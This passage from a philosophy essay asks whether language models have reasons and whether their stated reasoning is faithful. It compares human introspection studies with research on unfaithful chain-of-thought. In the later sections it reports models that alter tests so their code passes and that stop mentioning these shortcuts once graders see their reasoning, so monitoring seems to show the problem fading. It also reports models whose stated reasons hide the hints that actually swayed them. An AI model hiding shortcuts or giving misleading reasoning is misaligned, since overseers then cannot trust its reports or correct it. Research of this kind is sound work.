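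This explanation fails for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had used it for him before, its reference cannot have come from the training text. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something with it, so perhaps GPT-4 had such an intention.

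The intention might instead have belonged to a human being, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- *People who rated the model's answers in training.* But models without this training can probably introduce names too.
- *The model's makers.* But a team could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
- *The user.* But a random process could have produced the same prompt by chance.
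- *The reader.* But suppose that a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rains. We could use the sound to predict the weather, and it still would not be an English word.

Lederman and Mahowald's replies to the second and third suggestions assume that "Marion Starlight" would refer to Robespierre even in these unusual cases. Someone could say instead that with a random prompt the name refers to nobody, although we can easily see whom the description fits. They acknowledge that one could deny that the new names refer at all, but consider this a drawback because the names appear to be meaningful. The drawback does not seem very serious, so the argument gives only modest support to the view that models have intentions.

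Coding agents again provide stronger evidence. They often write out a plan and then follow it, which is close to what Bratman thinks intentions are for. The evidence would be stronger if an agent also turned down steps that conflicted with its plan, and kept to the plan when an equally good alternative came up. Whether the written plan is the one guiding the agent is a separate question.

### Answers that change with the prompt

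A small change in the wording of a question can lead a language model to give a very different answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. If a model defends a claim in one conversation and denies it in the next, it is hard to say whether the model believes the claim.

They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single agent has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. The replies are incompatible, and the second could explain almost any answer unless we have some independent way to tell what the model believes. The first is more promising. An agent that lasted for only one conversation could still have reasons during it, provided that its answers were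 coherent.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) add that isolated failures do not prove that an ability is missing. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many will answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. We do not conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible. But a model that changed its answer with every rewording of a question would be much less coherent than these people, so the strength of this reply depends on how common such failures are.

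A model may also be playing a role. Suppose it tells one user that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is true and another that nobody knows. Smith and colleagues describe three possible explanations. The second prompt may have changed what the model believes, perhaps by giving it a misleading news report. It may have led the model to play a character, such as a mathematician in a story set in 2020. Or the model may be trying to mislead the user. These are hard to tell apart in conversation because a model's words are almost the only actions we can observe. If a person says the ice is safe but will not walk on it, we can see what she really believes. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that can do more than talk.

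If a language model only ever plays characters, we might say that the characters have reasons and the model has none. When an actor plays a courier who turns left to get fuel, the actor turns because the script requires it, and his own beliefs and desires explain why he follows the script. The objection is good when nothing depends on the role except more dialogue, but it is weaker when playing the role means doing what the character does. Whoever plays a mathematician well enough to prove a new theorem has proved it, whereas an actor who plays a surgeon does not cure anyone. To explain why the proof uses one lemma rather than another, we would have to mention what the lemma contributes to the argument, whether or not the system was playing a part.

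### Whether predicting text leaves room for reasons

Some critics think we can explain what a language model does without attributing beliefs to it, because it is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the explanation in terms of prediction competes with the one in terms of beliefs and is the better of the two.

They doubt that the explanations compete. A neuroscientist can explain the courier's turn by the activity of her neurons, even though she also turned because she was low on fuel. Similarly, a network could have a reason for its output even though its calculations also explain that output. Predicting text can also require reasoning. It helps to be able to add when predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =", and to follow the argument when predicting the last line of a new proof. Training for prediction does not guarantee that a model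 will learn these skills, but it does not prevent the model from learning them. Millière and Buckner add that most models also go through further training that rewards other things, such as being helpful.

A study of a small model shows how training can lead to more than memorising. Researchers trained it to do a kind of addition in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. With much more training, it learned a general method, did well on new examples, and then lost the parts of the network it had used for memorising.

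The prediction explanation would also have to be the better one. It is simpler because it mentions no mental states, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that it fits whatever a model writes and so gives no specific predictions. If we say instead that a model can keep track of what other people believe, we can predict how it will do on new stories about people with false beliefs, and those predictions could be wrong.

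This is a strong reply to the claim that prediction rules out reasons, but it does not show that any particular answer had reasons behind it, because a model could have predicted that answer by memorising similar text. We therefore have to ask case by case whether reasons or memorising better explains the answer. A new proof is one of the cases that memorising explains worst.

### Commitments and norms

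In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons when someone challenges it, and to allow others to rely on it. A parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red has not made an assertion, because it does not grasp that being red rules out being green and implies having a colour. Language models do well on this requirement, since they can usually say what follows from a claim and what would count against it.

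It is harder to see how anyone could hold a model to what it says. If the proof had contained a mistake, PSI's reputation would have suffered, but the system would have had nothing to lose. Its defenders can answer that holding someone to a commitment need not involve punishment. We can point out a mistake and expect the speaker to correct it or withdraw the claim, and language models can do both. A model's earlier text is also part of the input for what it writes next, so a reason it gives early in a conversation can constrain what it does later, whereas an explanation of a loan classifier's score has no effect on the classifier.

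A language model that keeps no memory between conversations can at best take on commitments that it can fulfil within a single conversation. Similarly, a person who forgot everything overnight could make and keep a promise to be back by lunch, but we would be foolish to accept her promise to repay a loan in a year.

Friedman and Duede discuss a related view, mindshaping, which holds that we attribute beliefs and desires partly to influence people. When we tell a child that she wants to share her toys, we are also teaching her what someone who wants this would do. If this view is right, treating models as if they had commitments could help give them some, but only if it had a lasting effect on what they do.

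Another objection is that systems that optimise cannot respond to norms. An optimiser gives everything a weight and picks the option that scores highest, so it will break any rule if the gain is large enough. Someone who respects a norm does not weigh it against other gains in this way. For example, a mathematician rejects an invalid step however elegant the rest of the proof is.

This argument relies too heavily on how a system came about to show what it does. Training adjusts a network to improve its score, but the finished network need not calculate any score when it acts. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that had more offspring without making them all calculate how many they would have. Even a system that does optimise could first apply a rule and then choose only among the options the rule allows.

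The objection does identify a danger. Smith and colleagues note that training can unintentionally reward a model for altering the tests on its code so that the code passes. A model that does this treats the tests as an obstacle and is not responding to the norm they were meant to enforce. PSI's system produced a valid proof, but that alone does not show it cared about validity, because Lean would have rejected anything else. To find out, we could let it believe that nobody would check its work and see whether it still removed invalid steps.

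### From reasons to moral status

None of the evidence so far is evidence that language models are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be one. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism does not require a believer to be conscious or even intelligent. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly distinguish states that require little of a system, such as beliefs and desires on some theories, from states that require a lot, such as conscious experience. They think we can cautiously attribute the first kind to language models, as long as we make clear that we are using "belief" and "desire" in this less demanding sense.

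Some philosophers argue that beliefs and desires are enough for a system to have wellbeing, whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have defended a version of this argument, which relies on the theory that our lives go well to the extent that we get what we want:

1. Things go better for anything with desires when it gets what it wants, and worse when it does not.
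2. Some AI systems have desires.
3. So things can go better or worse for some AI systems.
4. If things can go better or worse for something, we have some moral reason to care how they go.
5. So we have some moral reason to care how things go for some AI systems.

The first premise is the weakest. Its defenders can point out that getting what we want seems to matter apart from how it feels. If a man wants his friends to be loyal and they secretly mock him for years, his life seems to be going worse than he thinks, even if he never finds out or feels any worse. But he is conscious, and his friends' loyalty matters to him in ways he can feel. The example shows that something can be bad for a conscious person without his feeling it, but the premise requires the stronger claim that something can be bad for a being that never feels anything.

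The word "desire" may also change its meaning between the first two premises. In the undemanding sense, a chess program counts as wanting to win because assuming that it does helps us predict its moves. The second premise is then easy to accept, but the first implies that we make things go worse for the program whenever we beat it. We could avoid this implication by using a richer sense, such as the one Friedman and Duede describe, in which someone who desires a thing is typically disposed to feel pleasure when she seems to have it and displeasure when she does not. The first premise is much more plausible in this sense, but the second then needs evidence that some AI systems can feel pleasure, and their skill at pursuing goals is not such evidence. Asking a model whether it minds losing would not settle the matter either, because it was trained on text in which many people describe what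 they mind.

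## Whether the reasons an agent states are the reasons it acted on

The easiest way for the dispatcher to find out why his courier took the longer road is to ask her. She knows more about the journey than he does, but she might lie about her reason or be mistaken about it. The same doubts apply when a language model gives a reason for its answer.

Psychologists and computer scientists test stated reasons in much the same way:

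1. They change one factor that the agent is unlikely to mention and keep everything else the same.
2. They see whether the choice changes.
3. They ask for the agent's reasons and see whether the factor is among them.

If a factor affects an agent's choice and the agent doesn't mention it, the stated reason is incomplete but not necessarily false. Suppose couriers stop at filling stations more often when the sign is red. A courier who says she stopped for fuel has left out the sign, but her need for fuel may still have been a reason she stopped. To test this, we would also have to change whether she needs fuel, by filling her tank and seeing if she still stops. Most experiments change only the unmentioned factor.

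### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known experiments of this kind are in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked why, they cited features such as the knit, weave and sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

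This experiment is more telling than most because the stockings were identical, so we know without a further test that the right-hand pair didn't have a better weave. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They guessed that shoppers look along the row from left to right and hold off choosing until late.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers hoped that this pair would make them think of Tide. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

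Some of these students may have been right. If 100 students learn the pairs and 20 then give the expected word, about 10 of those would have given it anyway, and we cannot tell which 10. Even for the others, the pair may have influenced their answer only because Tide was already familiar. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more.

People also cite factors that made no difference. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it were then shown it, and they predicted that it would have increased the impact. Nisbett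 and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses much as an onlooker would, by drawing on general ideas about what affects people.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes, so their experiments do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

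### The wrong photograph

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but complain that nobody was continuing its experiments. They had devised a new experiment that could detect when a particular person gave a false reason, instead of comparing groups.

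In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

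Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including trials in which they said later that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. In most of the remaining trials, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might be shown the photograph of a dark-haired woman and say that he had picked her for her dark hair. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for photographs that had not been switched.

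The participants may have noticed and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards showed otherwise, but interviews are a somewhat weak test of this, since the participants could have been too polite to admit it then as well.

The trick changes what people see after they have chosen, so it does not reveal what made them choose. A participant may have known that he liked the blonde woman's hair and forgotten it only when he was holding the wrong photograph. A few explanations fitted the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while looking at a solemn face. But the experiment shows that people can give a reason for a choice they never made, and that a listener cannot detect this from how sure they sound.

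Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical interpretation, on which people normally make up their reasons and the claim that a report is truthful needs defending. Their results do not establish this, because a way of finding reasons that fails when someone has secretly switched the photographs could still work well when nobody has.

### Whether we know our own reasons

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to reveal. In its view, the position of the stockings helped to cause the shoppers' decision process but was not part of it, so shoppers could be aware of how they were deciding without knowing that position had influenced them. The paper also objects that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it. Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes after the decision,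 and they allow that people might do better if interrupted while deciding.

Constantine Sandis replies instead that the right-hand stockings may have looked sheerer to the shoppers because of their position, and that the shoppers preferred them because they looked sheerer. Sheerness would then be their real motivating reason, even though they were mistaken about it, just as the courier was mistaken in believing that the closed station was open. Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, finds it odd to suppose that identical stockings looked different from the start. She adds that even if they did, the shoppers gave sheerness too much importance in their explanations. An experimenter could test Sandis's suggestion by having people rate the sheerness of each pair before they know they will have to choose.

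Keeling accepts that people sometimes make up reasons, but she thinks we have a special way of knowing our own. In her example, she tells a friend in a supermarket that the weekend will be sunny, and when the friend asks why she believes this, she replies, "The clouds look fine at the moment." She considers what supports the belief and takes that to be her reason for holding it, whereas her friend would have to study her behaviour to find out. Philosophers call this method transparency, because she answers a question about her mind by considering the world.

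Peter Carruthers has an argument that threatens this view. Keeling sets it out roughly like this:

1. When people make up reasons, they are interpreting themselves, in the way they interpret other people.
2. If they also had a special method for knowing their reasons, we would need to explain why they sometimes use it and sometimes do not.
3. Nobody has a principled explanation that covers all the cases.
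4. It is simpler to suppose that people always interpret themselves.

Keeling agrees that the brain's low-level processing is much the same whether we are explaining ourselves or someone else. But in her view, the person does something different in each case. To explain her own belief, a person considers what justifies it rather than what her behaviour suggests. Keeling therefore does not need a second method for cases where the explanation is mistaken. For example, a shopper who wonders why she prefers a pair of stockings looks for something good about them, finds that the weave is fine, and says so.

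This is a plausible account of what people do, but it makes the courier's answer less reliable than the dispatcher might have hoped. Keeling admits that what we say about our own reasons need not be more reliable than what others say about them. If the courier finds her reason by asking what favored the longer road, she is explaining herself the way Dray's historian explains Louis XIV, and she can make the same mistake of picking a good reason that was not the one acted on.

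Keeling also points out that nobody claims special knowledge of causes that are not reasons. That seems right, and it makes the shoppers' ignorance of the position effect less surprising. But we still need to explain why they gave a reason at all when they could have said they just picked one.

There is now much better evidence of how accurately people report the reasons for their ordinary choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed in nine ways, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and calculated the correlation between them and each person's reports, where 1 is a perfect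 match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used only one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, with the same options for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, with different options for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Other participants saw all of someone's choices and could earn money by guessing the weights correctly, but they were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. This suggests that people do not learn their reasons just by watching what they do, which supports Keeling. However, participants were asked only about attributes it would be sensible to care about, and not about whether they favoured the home on the right of the screen. The results are compatible with the stockings experiment if people know roughly how they weighed the considerations in front of them but miss influences they would not regard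 as considerations.

### Hints that models do not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues were the first to show, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), that this text can systematically misrepresent why a model gave its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples. In some prompts, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In other prompts, the user suggested an answer, which lowered a model's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on one set of tasks.

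One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the pattern, a model answered that it was plausible because Rooney is a footballer and shooting from outside the eighteen-yard box is part of football. With the pattern, when (A) was "implausible", it answered that the sentence was implausible because the phrase probably came from American football or golf. The facts about Rooney were the same both times, but the stated reason changed to fit the answer.

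In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

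Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, cite both studies as evidence that a model can write fluent reasoning that did not produce its answer. This is correct, but hints are a special case because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, so what it writes first makes little difference. When it has to multiply two large numbers or prove a theorem, it may need the written steps to get the right answer. And, as with the red sign, a hint can decide between answers when the model's stated reasons also have some influence.

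### Training that changes what a model writes

Written reasoning can also become less informative during training. Training can reward a model for shortcuts, such as altering the tests on its code, and teach it to stop mentioning them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which the grader could see the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the training run to 36.4% by the end.

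Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone monitoring only those words would have thought the problem was going away. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the first run.

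Anthropic has repeatedly and accidentally put similar pressure on its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that, as a result, people might see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it did not intend to. Later models could have the same problem if companies train them on the misleading reasoning. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic does not currently rely much on written reasoning to argue that its models are safe.

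A penalty that has nothing to do with shortcuts can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained publicly available models on tasks where cheating was possible. In some runs, they added a standard penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before. The models still learned to cheat, but wrote reasoning that described solving the problem honestly. Ordinary, honest-sounding reasoning may have been the easiest way to stay close to the original style.

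### Moral explanations that do not fit the choice

Kasat and colleagues looked for a different kind of mismatch by giving 13 models six moral dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife when he cannot afford to buy it. Other language models then classified the justifications in more than 600 responses using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at the first two stages is based on punishment and self-interest, at the next two on other people's expectations and on rules, and at the last two on abstract principles.

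The justification belonged to the last two stages in 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. The models' justifications and choices were generally associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often appealed to high principles while making choices that Kasat and colleagues thought more typical of the third and fourth stages. This gap was smallest for large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism" because they think the models have learned to sound morally mature.

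This is weaker evidence than the hint experiments. A man might steal the drug because a life matters more than property, or because his family would never forgive him if he did not. These justifications belong to different stages but support the same choice, so a choice probably has no stage of its own. Kasat and colleagues also did not change a factor to see whether the choice changed. The models did give much the same kind of justification for every dilemma, as we would expect if training had rewarded that style, but a person with firm principles might do the same.

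In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) further trained three small models on examples of either following or breaking social norms about fairness and cheating. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was hiding from a partner. The models trained on norm-breaking gave more self-interested justifications, sometimes in respectable-sounding phrases like "setting boundaries".

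Nguyen and colleagues argue that such justifications are useful to auditors even if a model makes them up afterwards, because they can help trace its behaviour to its training. Their experiment supports this, since the justifications changed when the training did. But an auditor who has learned what kind of text shaped a model still does not know what caused a particular choice.

### Models that describe themselves correctly

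Other experiments have found that models can report accurately on themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) describes one that resembles Morris and colleagues' study of people. The researchers trained models to choose between options, such as flats or holidays, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. A model might give natural light a large weight and noise a small one, for example. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute.

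The models reported their weights accurately. They could not have done this just by repeating what people usually want, because the weights were random. Further training on describing their choices made their reports more accurate, even for decisions that this training had not covered. Plunkett's group knew what the weights were supposed to be because they had chosen them, whereas Morris and colleagues had to estimate people's weights from their choices.

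Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested reports of inner states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of activity in a model that corresponds to a concept, then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, though this is far better than guessing, since it could have named any of a huge number of concepts. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

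Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles the one with the switched photographs. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's reply, as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity from before the inserted word, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. The experiment also shows that an outsider can produce a sincere-sounding false reason by tampering with that activity.

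### How the two cases differ

People and models both give explanations that fit the choice and sound sensible, whether or not they are true. Models may resemble people in this way because they learn from text in which people explain themselves, and people rarely write that they bought something because it was displayed on the right.

But a model is much easier to test than a person. If an experimenter moves the stockings and asks the same shopper again, she will remember her first answer. He therefore has to compare different people, and can never be sure what any one of them would have done if the stockings had been arranged differently. A researcher can give a model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, and no run affects the next. She can even fix the random numbers used to pick the model's words, so that the hint is the only difference between two runs. This comes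 much closer to what Pearl's method requires, which is to change one thing and leave the background facts alone.

She can also look inside the model and alter what she finds, as Lindsey did. Neuroscientists can do this to people only very crudely. These advantages help researchers who have access to the model, but a customer who sees only the answer is in much the same position as the dispatcher.

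Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained their choices after making them, so the explanations could not have influenced the choices. A model usually writes its reasoning before its answer, and that text is part of the input from which it produces the answer. Researchers can therefore test whether the reasoning caused the answer by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the reasoning did not cause it. If the answer changes, the reasoning influenced it, although the model may still have left out a hint that influenced the reasoning.

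Finally, training can make a model's reports better, as in Plunkett's experiment, or worse, as at Google, so results about one model's honesty may not apply to its next version. People also learn which reasons others will accept, but nobody can grade a person's unspoken thoughts thousands of times and adjust her brain after each one.

### What the experiments leave standing

These findings undermine the use of stated reasons as evidence, but not the practice of explaining actions by reasons, because that practice never depended on people's own accounts. Dray's historian had to work through Louis XIV's calculation himself, and Davidson's "because" concerns what moved the man to exercise, not what he would say about it. Calling a stated reason false also assumes that something else explains the choice.

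Sometimes a different reason explains an agent's behaviour better than the one it states. The models that cheated while describing honest work are an example. Tampering with the tests makes no sense if they were trying to solve the problem, as they claimed, but it is what we should expect if their aim was a high score. The second explanation is better whether or not such models literally have aims.

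The stockings are more of a problem for the account. Position was a cause of the shopper's choice and not a reason for it, since nobody would think that being on the right counted in favour of a pair. She had a reason to choose *some* pair, because an interviewer had asked her to, but perhaps no reason to choose that one over the others. Bratman's choice between two equally good bookshops was similar, except that he knew he had no reason to prefer either. The good reasons account can accept a few such cases. It would explain much less than it seems to if most of our choices were like this, but Morris and colleagues' results suggest that they are not.

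The dispatcher can still learn something from what his courier tells him. Her answer is a hypothesis from someone who knows what she believed and wanted that day, and he can check it against what she does next. He should give it more weight when it concerns something she would have been considering, such as her fuel, and less when he suspects an influence she would be embarrassed by or never think of. With a model, he should also want to know whether its training rewarded it for giving reasons that sound good.
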